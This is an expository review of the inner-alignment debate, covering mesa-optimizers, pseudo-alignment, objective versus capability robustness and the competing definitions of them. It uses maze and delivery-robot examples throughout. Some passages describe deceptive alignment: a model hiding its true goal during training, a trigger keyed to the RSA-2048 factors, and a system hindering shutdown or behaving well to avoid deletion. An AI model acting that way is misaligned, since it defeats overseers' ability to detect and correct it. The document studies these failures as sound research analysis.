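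Hubinger and colleagues defined a system's *behavioral objective* as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. But they noted that any behavior, even a bottle cap's, is optimal for the objective of behaving in exactly that way.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* discussed the problem in the comments. One suggested inferring a reward function from a system's behavior in new situations, then measuring how much training another system needs to do equally well by that function. Needing more training would indicate that the first system was more competent. Another commenter warned that if the inference assumes a system plans well when it plans badly, the system's mistakes will look like an unusual goal. One practical answer in the discussion was that people can often tell bad planning from an unusual goal by running more experiments,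 such as giving the system a little more training.

The idea soon became popular without the theory of mesa-optimizers. Matthew Barnett summarized Mikulik's note in the 30 September 2019 issue of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought the distinction was critical for understanding why a failure of robustness could lead to catastrophe. Shah strongly agreed, and preferred to consider only whether a model's capabilities are robust while its goal is not, leaving aside the "much hairier question" of whether the model searches internally.

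Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) reported that others also wanted to avoid the "baggage" of optimization, while some thought it would be useful to bring the concept back later. The simpler version covers the lift robot whether or not it plans its routes by searching, but it omits the mechanism, which was the main reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting competence to survive a shift even when the goal does not.

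### The premises behind the split

The case for treating competent failures separately rests on three premises: they do more harm than incompetent failures, they may become a larger problem as systems become more capable, and the usual remedies for distribution shift may not prevent them. None of these works sets out the three premises together.

Christiano and Mikulik both argued that competent failures are more harmful than incompetent ones. Mikulik's example was a system capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down, which a confused system would be unlikely to do. The argument is plausible for very capable systems whose goals conflict with ours, but it does not show that competent failures are worse in general. A confused agent in charge of a power grid could do far more damage than a robot that competently delivers parcels to the wrong place.

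Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks and larger models would make mesa-optimizers more likely, although a larger model could also represent the base objective more accurately. They assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and acknowledged that this needed more work. A later comment on Mikulik's note made the stronger claim that "we might also expect" failures of capability to go away with scale while failures of alignment get worse.

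Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least thirty, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures consistent errors, and variance measures errors that change from one attempt to the next. If Robot B went to the lift every time, its errors would be all bias. Across the tests, which included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models were more inconsistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family of language models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy.

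In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, as a simple model of a mesa-optimizer. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

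This is evidence against assuming that more capable systems will fail more coherently, but it does not settle the question about goals. A model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake has high bias without having a wrong goal. The tests did not include a situation like the forty-first building, where two goals that had matched in training required different actions. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and they worry that bias would come to account for most of the error where such flaws exist.

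The premise about remedies has a good argument behind it, which is that competence alone does not protect against pursuing the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal version. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but pursuing one of them elsewhere would be very bad by the standard of the other. A training procedure that could return any robustly capable agent that does well in training may then return one that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The proof shows that this is possible but does not estimate how often it would happen.

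Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that *adversarial training*, which seeks out situations where a model fails and trains the model on them, would be enough. Those situations would have to rule out every wrong objective that training finds more easily than the right one. If training favors objectives with shorter descriptions, an objective 20 bits long could have about a million shorter rivals, and one 40 bits long about a trillion. These counts may overstate the difficulty, because one situation can rule out many rivals. They also worried that a system might learn what the base objective is before training changes its own goal, and then become deceptively aligned. Further training would reward it for hiding the difference between the two.

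Neither concern applies to the simple delivery robot, because training it in more varied buildings could teach it the right destination. The argument that competent failures needed different remedies therefore depended on more complicated objectives or on deception. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had only theory and invented examples to support it.

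## The objection that this was ordinary generalization failure

On 18 July 2020, a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist posted a question on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Its title was "Why is pseudo-alignment 'worse' than other ways ML can fail to generalize?", where ML stands for machine learning. Nostalgebraist had just read *Risks from Learned Optimization* and could not see what it added to the familiar point that models can fail outside their training distribution. The objection rests on four premises:

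1. The paper's red-door maze is a textbook generalization failure.
2. The same failure can happen with or without a mesa-optimizer.
3. Competence survives in ordinary failures too, since even a simple classifier can understand new data well and apply the wrong rule to it.
4. Only deception is unlike the failures machine learning already has, and it needs correspondingly exotic conditions.

If all four are true, "pseudo-alignment" is mostly a new label for an old problem.

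### The maze with red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A second objective, which nobody wrote down, would give 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise. The two give the same values in every training maze. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It is robustly aligned if it goes to the blue doors and pseudo-aligned if it goes to the red objects.

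Suppose there are 100 new mazes, each with one blue door and one red vase, and a trial ends when the agent reaches either or runs out of time. Three agents all had perfect scores in training. One goes to doors, one goes to red things, and one memorized sequences of turns that don't work in the new mazes. The third agent reaches the door by chance in 10 mazes and the vase in another 10.

| | Score for reaching doors | Score for reaching red things |
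|---|---|---|
| Door-seeker | 100 | 0 |
| Red-seeker | 0 | 100 |
| Lost agent | 10 | 10 |

The red-seeker does worse on the base objective than the agent that is lost. Its skill is visible only in the second column, which a researcher could not fill in without first suspecting that color mattered.

The red-seeker's failure is a standard case of poor generalization. A feature that accompanies the right answer in training stops doing so, as brightness does in the tank legend. The usual remedy also applies, since painting some of the training doors blue would make the red-seeker start to lose reward. In his reply, Hubinger "certainly" agreed that pseudo-alignment is a type of robustness problem, and said that whether it was a new type mattered less to him than the paper's analysis of it.

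### Wrong goals without search

The second premise is also correct. A red-seeker could compare routes and choose the shortest one to something red, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. It could also run on two reflexes, turning toward red if any is visible and otherwise following the left-hand wall. Either version might end up at the vase.

People who favored the new concepts had already conceded this. In January 2020, a post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more technical sister site, recommended the phrase "malign generalization" in place of "mesa-optimizers". Shah strongly agreed, though he pointed out that the author had written it just after a conversation with him. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, but expected them to have the generalization problem anyway.

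The following month, another forum member asked how inner alignment differs from robustness. The questioner compared a self-driving car that misses a red light in its first snowfall with an advanced AI that had behaved well only to avoid deletion. The car seems to lack competence, while the AI seems to have had bad intentions all along. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning just receives inputs and selects actions, and the questioner could not identify anything in it as an intention.

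Hubinger first answered that inner alignment, as the paper defines it, concerns the objective that a learned search process uses, so there is something definite to look for inside the model. He also thought it fairly reasonable to contrast competence with intent, as *2-D Robustness* does, and said that his own maze example showed that one could fail without the other in agents that were not obviously searching. The first answer is more precise, but it excludes the red-seeker that runs on reflexes. The second includes that agent but does not specify where to find its intention.

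### Whether a classifier can be competent at the wrong task

Nostalgebraist uses the third premise to challenge the idea that these failures are special because the system remains competent. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of objects "door" or "not a door". All the doors in its training pictures are red and nothing else is, so it learns to measure redness and compare it with a threshold. Later it labels a blue door "not a door" and a red vase "door". Both answers are wrong, but the classifier measured the colors accurately and applied its rule correctly, so in nostalgebraist's terms its capabilities generalized.

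One difficulty, as with the bottle cap, is that any system perfectly follows a rule that merely lists its outputs. Saying that a system competently followed an unintended rule is therefore informative only if someone can describe the rule without listing the outputs, and only if the system could have followed it badly. The redness classifier just about meets both conditions, because the word "red" describes its rule and it might have misjudged colors in dim light.

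The maze agent qualifies much more clearly. It has to find its way through a maze it has never seen, and the same skill would serve it equally well if it were looking for doors. The classifier's sense of color doesn't help it recognize a blue door. The premise is true, but the amount of competence that survives varies a great deal. Nostalgebraist's example shows that classifiers are at the low end of this scale, but it doesn't show that the scale is unimportant, since an agent that keeps more competence can do more harm in pursuit of the wrong thing.

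It can be hard to tell whether a real case is a capability failure or an objective failure, as a later exchange in the comments on *2-D Robustness* illustrates. One commenter gave a picture that fools an image classifier as an example of a pure capability failure. Another asked why it was not an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A third replied that the training objective had been to minimize a loss, and that a classifier can do this well by using features that an adversary can easily disturb. This commenter's clearer example of capability failure was robots that plan by searching, which often score badly on a human-written reward function in a new setting because the search is too difficult.

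### A more dangerous subset

Hubinger accepted that pseudo-alignment is a robustness problem but argued that it was worth studying because it is an especially dangerous one. He placed pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers within a wider class of failures, and that class within robustness problems in general, and he considered each narrower class more dangerous.

He called the middle class "objective generalization without capability generalization". Taken literally, this describes a system that keeps the right goal but loses its competence, like the car in the snow. He must have meant the reverse, capability generalization without objective generalization, since that is the failure the paper describes and the one he thought more worrying.

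Even with this correction, the classes do not quite nest, because pseudo-alignment is a property of a system, whereas the middle class consists of failures. A mesa-optimizer that aims at red things might also be unable to handle the new mazes. It would then be pseudo-aligned but still fail through incompetence. *2-D Robustness* allows for this, since the first of its two outcomes is a mesa-optimizer that simply breaks. Hubinger's ranking is better read as a claim that a system that searches, has the wrong objective and keeps its abilities is more dangerous than one with only some of these features. That is plausible, but the reply offered no evidence on how common such systems would be.

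Shah defended the paper differently. He thought its main point was that capabilities can generalize while objectives do not, though he noted that at least some of its authors disagreed. He conceded that people already knew about this kind of failure, but argued that few had paid it much attention and that those who described their work as "robustness" had not distinguished failures of capability from failures of objective.

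The AI safety agendas of 2016 and 2017 support Shah's claim, as does the lava world, whose scores did not distinguish the two kinds of failure. His claim is weaker for machine learning as a whole. Researchers who found that a skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink had identified a particular wrong rule that worked well in training, even if they did not describe the classifier as competent at finding ink.

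### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, found the other answers adequate but not very satisfying. He thought "generalization failure" suggests a model that looked for patterns and fitted noise instead, while "pseudo-alignment" suggests a system that learned something real and can use it, but still does not do what people intended. The red-seeker fits the second description, because redness marked every door in training. However, researchers who study distribution shift already know that real patterns can stop holding, so Demski's point is mainly about what the terms suggest.

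His more substantial answer relied on a distinction he had drawn in *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) between two things that people call optimization. *Selection* means choosing among candidates, as a search program does when it scores many plans and keeps the best. *Control* means steering the world in some direction, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature, without necessarily comparing alternatives. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had defined optimizers by selection alone, and Demski did not want to restrict the word that way.

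A learned model that searches internally is a *mesa-searcher*, and one that reliably steers the world in a particular direction is a *mesa-controller*. The red-seeker that runs on reflexes is a mesa-controller. A program that compares every route through a maze and prints the best one, without moving anything, is a mesa-searcher. A robot that plans a route to the vase and then drives there is both.

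Demski then considered whether each concept answered nostalgebraist's objection. Mesa-controllers differ from most generalization failures in their effect on the world, but he admitted that inventing a new term for this would be a little odd when one could say "impactful generalization failures". Mesa-searchers are more clearly a distinct phenomenon, particularly if the task did not call for searching, but it is less obvious why they would be dangerous. Only the combination of the two is both distinct and a safety concern. He considered the combination plausible because a system that searches already has the machinery for complicated planning.

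In the maze, the two red-seekers fail in the same way until something blocks their path. If the corridor to the vase is closed by a gate, the one with reflexes may push against it forever, while the planner looks for another route. Search therefore helps explain why competence might survive a change in surroundings, which the phrase "impactful generalization failures" does not. But whether training tends to produce such planners is an empirical question, and in 2020 Demski had only a plausibility argument that it does.

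Another of nostalgebraist's complaints led Demski to an example. The paper's introduction warned that "safety properties of the base optimizer" might not transfer to a mesa-optimizer. (One version of the paper refers instead to properties of the base optimizer's *objective*, which is somewhat clearer.) Nostalgebraist could think of no such property except a guarantee about the models that training tends to produce, and argued that if this guarantee failed for mesa-optimizers, the failure would show up in the mathematics whether or not anyone had thought of mesa-optimizers. Hubinger explained that a guarantee about the best possible model may not hold for the models training finds.

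Demski largely agreed with nostalgebraist. He expected that a really robust safety argument would not need to mention inner optimization, because it would rule out those failures along with all the others. But he thought the idea could still help people notice mistakes. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He had seen it as a kind of rational ideal until he encountered an argument that some of those programs would contain agents with reasons to manipulate the predictions. Someone who thought this method very unlikely to fail at generalizing might change their mind on hearing that argument. Nostalgebraist evidently still doubted the argument in August 2024, when he posted a question titled "Am I confused about the 'malign universal prior' argument?"

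### Failures on the training distribution

One commenter replying to nostalgebraist rejected the assumption, shared by both sides, that the harm would appear only under distribution shift. The commenter admitted that pseudo-alignment is a problem of distribution shift by the paper's definition, but expected that in practice some approximately aligned mesa-optimizers would do very bad things *on* the training distribution without anyone noticing.

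This could happen if one training maze in a thousand had a blue door. The red-seeker would fail in those mazes, but its average score would still be 99.9%. Training might not remove such a small flaw, and someone who looked only at the average might miss it. The result would be very bad only if a mistake in one of those rare mazes could do serious harm.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later essay, makes a related argument about language models. A truly aligned system probably wouldn't tell its graders everything they most wanted to hear, or do all of their math problems without complaint. Graders who don't recognize this will systematically select for the wrong behavior, even in familiar situations. In the case of the rare blue door, by contrast, the reward for reaching doors was correct, but training did not fully optimize it. Machine learning has long had both rare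 errors and bad labels, so neither case supports the claim that pseudo-alignment is new. But both show that testing on unfamiliar inputs would not find every system with the wrong goal.

### Inner failures that are really outer failures

A few months later, a second dispute reached some of the same conclusions from another direction. John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that most of the standard examples of inner misalignment carried the wrong label. He defined the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward in training:

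π\* = argmax_π E_train[total reward].

Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly after deployment. If the policy was optimal by the training setup's standard, then the setup gave the highest score to a harmful policy, which Wentworth called an outer alignment failure. If the policy was not optimal, then training failed to optimize fully. He concluded that if outer alignment holds, inner alignment failures can only result from imperfect optimization.

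He illustrated this with human evolution. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a desire for them did not reduce reproductive fitness there, and he classed the modern desire as an outer failure. Masturbation did exist, and he presumed that it slightly reduced fitness. Evolution had not eliminated it despite this, so he classed it as an inner failure.

By the same argument, the red-seeker is an outer failure, because it earned every available reward in the original training mazes. It would be an inner failure if one in a thousand training mazes had contained a blue door and training had still produced the red-seeker.

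Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that developers can never make training identical to deployment, so almost every problem in practice would count as outer misalignment. Wentworth replied that training does not have to match deployment, as long as the system's architecture can handle the shifts that matter. Ngo preferred what he regarded as the conventional division, in which bad behavior is an outer problem if the training reward, or a natural extension of it, would have rewarded it highly. It is an inner problem if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its own goals, and only a robustness problem otherwise.

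Hubinger wanted outer alignment to depend only on the reward function, so he also disagreed with Wentworth. Hubinger defined a reward function as outer aligned if, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, every model that is optimal for it is aligned. The data include every situation the model will meet in deployment. A reward for reaching doors passes this test because the best policy for a world that contains blue doors will go to them.

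Wentworth answered that unlimited data do not remove the effects of a shift, because it also matters how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that among patients with identical MRI scans, 60% had cancer at the training hospital but only 30% do at the next one. The best yes-or-no answer for that scan then changes from yes to no. Hubinger's definition for supervised learning required the best answer on every data point, but here the best answer depends on which hospital's patients are counted. For reinforcement learning, he proposed judging policies in the environment they would face, which avoids the difficulty by including the deployment distribution in the definition.

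The definitions also distinguish competent from incompetent failures. The table shows how they apply to two kinds of red-seeking agent and to the agent that memorized turns.

| | Plans routes to red things | Reaches red things by reflex | Gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's original argument | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Ngo's division | Inner | Robustness only | Robustness only |
| Hubinger's broad definition | Inner | Inner | Inner |

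In the discussion, Hubinger offered a broad definition of inner alignment for models that might not be mesa-optimizers. Under this definition, a trained model is inner aligned if it behaves well according to the base objective. Ngo pointed out that this would count any capability problem as an inner alignment failure. Wentworth's argument has the same effect under the opposite label. Neither separates the red-seeker from the lost agent, which had been the purpose of the split. Ngo's division separates them only if the red-seeker searches. Hubinger thought capability problems could be excluded without mentioning mesa-optimizers, perhaps by using the two-axis picture, but said that this was much trickier and was a major reason the paper had defined inner alignment so narrowly.

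Another commenter used the red-door maze to suggest a more practical test. If the reward is for reaching red objects, it will not train the right behavior for mazes with blue doors, so the designers should change the reward. If the reward is for reaching the exit, at least one optimal policy is aligned, and the designers should change the mazes so that training finds it. The commenter acknowledged that changing even a good reward may sometimes be easier than finding the right mazes.

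Wentworth eventually updated his post. He now thought that Hubinger and Ngo were using "inner alignment" for generalization error whether or not the model contained an optimizer, although Ngo had in fact said that the term should apply only to mesa-optimizers. Wentworth considered the broader definitions reasonable but the names misleading, and restated his argument as

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment.

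From this he inferred that mesa-optimizers pose a separate problem only insofar as they take advantage of flaws in how training works. That inference goes too far, because the formula implies only that a system with none of the three faults is safe, with or without a mesa-optimizer. Once a generalization error has occurred, a mesa-optimizer can still matter. For example, a red-seeker that can plan its way around a closed gate is a bigger problem than one that cannot, even if the same gap in the training data produced both.

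Hubinger accepted nostalgebraist's second premise, that generalization error can happen without a mesa-optimizer. He wrote that, in hindsight, the paper should probably have reserved "inner alignment" for the general problem and used a term such as "mesa-alignment" for the narrow one. The confusion continued in a later discussion, *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, where a commenter blamed it on terms invented by people doing philosophy rather than machine learning, and added that in practice inner misalignment is "basically not a thing". That claim holds for the planning red-seeker under Wentworth's original definition, but not under Ngo's.

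### An old phenomenon and a possible new category

Nostalgebraist was right that the phenomenon was not new, and most people who replied agreed. Even deception, which had been treated as an exception, may not have been new. One commenter recalled arguments more than a decade old that an AI has reason to behave well while it depends on humans, whatever it wants, so good behavior is better evidence of intelligence than of benevolence. Those arguments concerned actual agents evaluated by humans, and Hubinger and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to the possible outcomes of a training process, in which a reward function evaluates behavior.

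A category can be useful even if everything in it is familiar. This one helps an engineer recognize that better navigation is unlikely to help a robot with the wrong destination, such as the delivery robot that always reached the lift. But it offers no new remedy for the red-seeker, which the engineer would still fix in the ordinary way, by adding blue doors to its training.

The category is also useful only to the extent that people can apply it. Shah conceded in his reply to nostalgebraist that the line between the two kinds of failure was blurry. He later commented on a post in which Hubinger clarified his terms, saying he preferred not to separate the two. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, and saw no clear boundary between robust capabilities and robust objectives.

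Deception is the strongest reason to think that some competent failures need different remedies. In another discussion, Hubinger described a model that behaves perfectly in training, so training does not correct it, and turns harmful when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Developers could paint a door blue in training, but they could not add those factors to the training data without first finding them. Nostalgebraist had exempted this kind of case from the objection at the start.

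## Objective robustness and the attempts to define it, 2020 to 2021

None of the definitions in the dispute with Wentworth reliably distinguished an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that fails through incompetence. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020) proposed a vocabulary that would make this distinction. It introduced the term *objective robustness* for the property that the first kind of agent lacks.

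### Seven definitions and three implications

Most of the definitions rely on the behavioral objective, the goal that a system appears to pursue.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent does nothing that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans |
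| Outer alignment | Every model that is optimal for the training objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned |
| Robustness | The agent does well on the base objective, even outside the training distribution |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent does well on its own behavioral objective, even outside the training distribution |
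| Inner alignment | The agent is a mesa-optimizer, and the optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

Hubinger refers to optimal policies in order to set mistakes aside. Intent alignment and objective robustness concern what would happen if the system pursued its apparent goal flawlessly, while capability robustness concerns how well it actually pursues that goal. He then draws three implications:

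inner alignment ⇒ objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness ⇒ intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

The first implication rests on the idea that a mesa-optimizer's behavior should reveal the objective it searches with. If that objective agrees with the base objective, so will the behavioral objective, which is the goal the system appears to pursue. Demski later pointed out that this assumes the system is capable enough for its behavior to match its objective. The second implication is that if the base objective captures what people want and the behavioral objective agrees with it, then the behavioral objective is acceptable to people. The third adds that the system pursues this objective competently in new situations.

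The arrows run in only one direction. For example, a system that does no internal search can have objective robustness, although the term "inner alignment" does not apply to it. Hubinger also grouped the same parts differently, so that objective robustness and capability robustness together give robustness, which combines with outer alignment to give impact alignment.

This vocabulary describes the delivery robots well, at least on a natural reading of their behavior. The robot that takes parcels to the lift is capability robust but not objective robust, whether it plans its route or follows reflexes. The robot that circles the entrance lacks capability robustness. Hubinger classed deceptive alignment as an inner alignment failure if deception requires mesa-optimization, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness.

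### Objections to the definitions

One commenter soon asked whether an objective could be safe for a weak system but unsafe for a strong one. For example, a weak robot that wants to beat someone at chess just plays good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's wording implies that neither robot is intent aligned, because the optimal policy for winning might include the drug. A system could therefore fail to be intent aligned without ever doing harm. The same commenter noticed that an early version defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, and Hubinger reworded one of the definitions.

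A later reviewer was more critical, finding the definitions confusing and wanting mathematical notation, with the concepts made precise in at least one very simple model. The reviewer wrote that "for me, it is the absence of mathematics which is difficult!" The reviewer also thought it far from clear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is, or how well a system must do to count as doing "well". No system can do well in every conceivable situation, so the definition of capability robustness must limit the situations it covers.

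The reviewer also tested the third implication with the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's goals are good and the result is catastrophic, so by Hubinger's implication the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense. The mistake could be called a failure of competence, though the researcher might be excellent at the job otherwise. The implication holds only if doing "well" excludes every serious mistake, a standard few systems or people would meet.

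### Two framings of the problem

In June 2021, Jack Koch, who posts as jbkjr, and Lauro Langosco published *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, which reported experiments with game-playing agents that kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. In a separate discussion post published with the experiments, they returned to the question of terms and argued that researchers had been framing the underlying problem in two ways.

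Hubinger's approach, called *objective-focused*, starts from the goals of intelligent systems. Designers should first find a training objective that would be right in every situation the model will meet, then make sure the model adopts it as its own. The approach associated with Shah, called *generalization-focused*, starts from behavior. Designers should first get the behavior they want on the training distribution, then make sure the model behaves acceptably everywhere else. Shah called these two aims "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations".

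"Outer alignment" means something different in each framing. If the delivery company records deliveries with a sensor on the wall by the lift, the reward is right in all forty training buildings but wrong in the forty-first.

| | Objective-focused | Generalization-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment requires | A reward that is right in every situation the robot will meet | A reward that produces the right behavior in training |
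| Is the sensor's reward outer aligned? | No | Yes |
| Going to the lift in the forty-first building is | An outer alignment failure | A robustness failure |

Any reward that meets the objective-focused standard also meets the weaker one, but the reverse is not true. Koch and Langosco thought the weaker standard was more useful to developers, who can check how a model behaves in training but cannot examine its objective in every possible situation. The score that the sensor would give in the forty-first building also has no influence on the robot, because training never computes it. Hubinger had conceded in an earlier exchange that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down when it isn't.

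In July 2021, Demski described a problem that the generalization-focused framing has of its own. It measures objective robustness against the base objective outside training, even though the base objective can affect the model only through its evaluations in training. Information about what to do in the forty-first building must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the model's inductive biases. Demski suggested requiring only that the behavioral objective generalize *acceptably*, and Shah strongly agreed. Shah did not expect a formal guarantee. He hoped that a combination of imperfect methods would be enough, such as retraining the system regularly as the world changes, or training several models and acting only when they all agree.

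Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused framing. He added that the discussion post should not count as independent support for his view, because its account of that framing drew on his presentations, comments and conversations with Koch and Langosco.

### How two kinds of robustness become one

Koch and Langosco's main criticism of the objective-focused approach was that its two kinds of robustness are not really separate, because it defines the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behavior.

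Let π be any policy, however foolish, and define a reward that simply checks whether the system acts as π would:

R_π(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise.

No system can score more than 0 in total, and a system that follows π scores exactly 0 in every situation. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own R_π. This is the bottle cap's objective again, which Hubinger and colleagues had written with 1 and 0 in place of 0 and −1. (The difference matters only when episodes vary in length, because a reward of 1 per step would give the system a reason to prolong the episode.)

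If IRL assumes that the robot circling the entrance is acting optimally, R_π is a valid answer, and circling earns the maximum score. A robot that went to the mail room would lose a point for every move that the circling robot would not have made. By this standard, the circling robot is fully competent, and so is every other system, so capability robustness can never fail.

An obvious fix is to judge competence by the base objective, which rewards deliveries to the mail room, but this makes every capability failure an objective failure too. The circling robot then counts as incompetent. Because it never delivers anything, it also does not appear to be pursuing deliveries, so its behavioral objective differs from the base objective.

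| Competence judged by | Robot that circles | Robot that goes to the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recovered objective | Competent, wrong objective | Competent, wrong objective |
| The base objective | Incompetent, wrong objective | Incompetent, wrong objective |

Neither standard distinguishes the two robots, which was the purpose of having two axes.

Koch and Langosco also considered inferring the objective from a limited set of observations, such as the robot's behavior in training. This avoids R_π but leaves too many other possible objectives, because "go to the lift" and "go to the mail room" fit the training trips equally well. Observing the robot in every possible situation would show everything it would do, but then nobody would need to know its objective to tell whether it was safe.

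The problem goes back to the source of the definition, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In that paper, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between the reward given to an agent and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from its policy. They listed training that stalls early and agents that explore too little among its causes, either of which could easily produce an agent that is merely bad at its task. The gap covered everything that can go wrong between a reward and the resulting behavior, and they did not design it to separate wrong goals from incompetence.

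### Why behavior does not settle the question

IRL could instead allow for mistakes. It might then infer that the circling robot's goal is to reach the mail room but that it navigates badly. This requires a way to distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already proved that behavior alone is not enough to tell them apart.

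They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and errors. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

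For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state.

The lift robot's behavior fits at least three descriptions. Its goal may be to reach the lift, and it may be good at getting there. Its goal may be to reach the mail room, but it always mistakes the lift for the mail room. Or its goal may be to avoid lifts, but it plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should. The first description is a failure of objective robustness, while in the second the robot has the right goal but a faulty planner.

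People would normally dismiss the third description as absurdly complicated, and might hope that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not. They measure the complexity K of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair can be used to calculate π, and a few short instructions then convert π into a trivial pair, such as a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a version of R_π. It follows that

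K(trivial pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The trivial pair is therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so "good at reaching lifts" and "perfectly bad at avoiding lifts" are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the descriptions people find sensible are more complex than the trivial ones. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are and how much people's judgments about what is rational vary. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions.

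Observing an agent in more environments does not necessarily reveal its objective. One commenter on Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) proposed defining a system's true objective as the one consistent with its actions in every possible environment. The commenter cited a proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. But the commenter acknowledged that the proof assumes the agent acts optimally. That assumption is reasonable for the lift robot but false for a robot that gets lost, so an experimenter would have to know which kind of robot they were studying before using the method.

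### Proposals for telling the failures apart

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* drew on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper to question why two axes should be better than one if a policy cannot be divided into a planner and a reward. The reply was that the paper rules out this division only when it is based on behavior without further assumptions, and "we have additional information all the time!" For example, researchers can *fine-tune* a model, which means giving it a little more training, or *prompt* it differently, which means changing the instructions in its input. If a language model fails at a task but succeeds when someone rewords the request, it already had the ability.

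Fine-tuning the delivery robots would measure how much of their skill survived the change of surroundings. Suppose the company gives each robot a few training trips to distant mail rooms. The lift robot can already navigate, so it might only need to learn a new destination. The circling robot would probably need much more practice, unless its only problem was the unfamiliar floor tiles. However, the experiment might not distinguish a robot whose goal is to reach the lift from one that misidentifies the lift as the mail room, because a few corrections could fix either. For most practical purposes the company may not care about this difference, since both robots deliver parcels to the wrong place.

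William_S, a forum user who wanted a measure of competence that depended less on human judgment, suggested the retraining measure in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. It appears to avoid the collapse because it is based on how much training a fresh system needs to match a behavior, as judged by the inferred reward, rather than on whether the behavior is optimal. A robot that pushes against a wall would get a low score because its behavior would be easy to match.

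But the measure still depends on IRL inferring a sensible reward. If IRL returns R_π, the new system is learning to copy the old one, and the number of steps depends on how hard π is to copy. A robot that made a fixed but arbitrary movement in each of a million situations would be useless, yet copying it could take longer than learning to navigate. The measure would then rank it as more competent than the lift robot. William_S also considered training the new system by direct imitation, which doesn't require inferring a reward, but was less sure how to tell when it had become as competent as the original.

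Koch, Langosco and colleagues instead changed the definition of the behavioral objective in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper on their experiments. They borrowed the idea of the *intentional stance*, which says that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it will do, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally. This definition explicitly rules out R_π, because anyone who can calculate R_π already knows the policy. By contrast, describing the robot as heading for the lift helps predict where it will go in a 42nd building where nobody has tested it.

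This is probably the best of the proposals, and it matches how people would describe the two delivery robots. But usefulness is a matter of degree and depends on who is making the prediction. jbkjr and Langosco admitted that they had used the concept informally and that a more rigorous definition would be desirable. They also warned in the discussion post that a powerful system might act on a complicated mixture of rules that worked in training, in which case describing its objectives would do little to help people predict its behavior.

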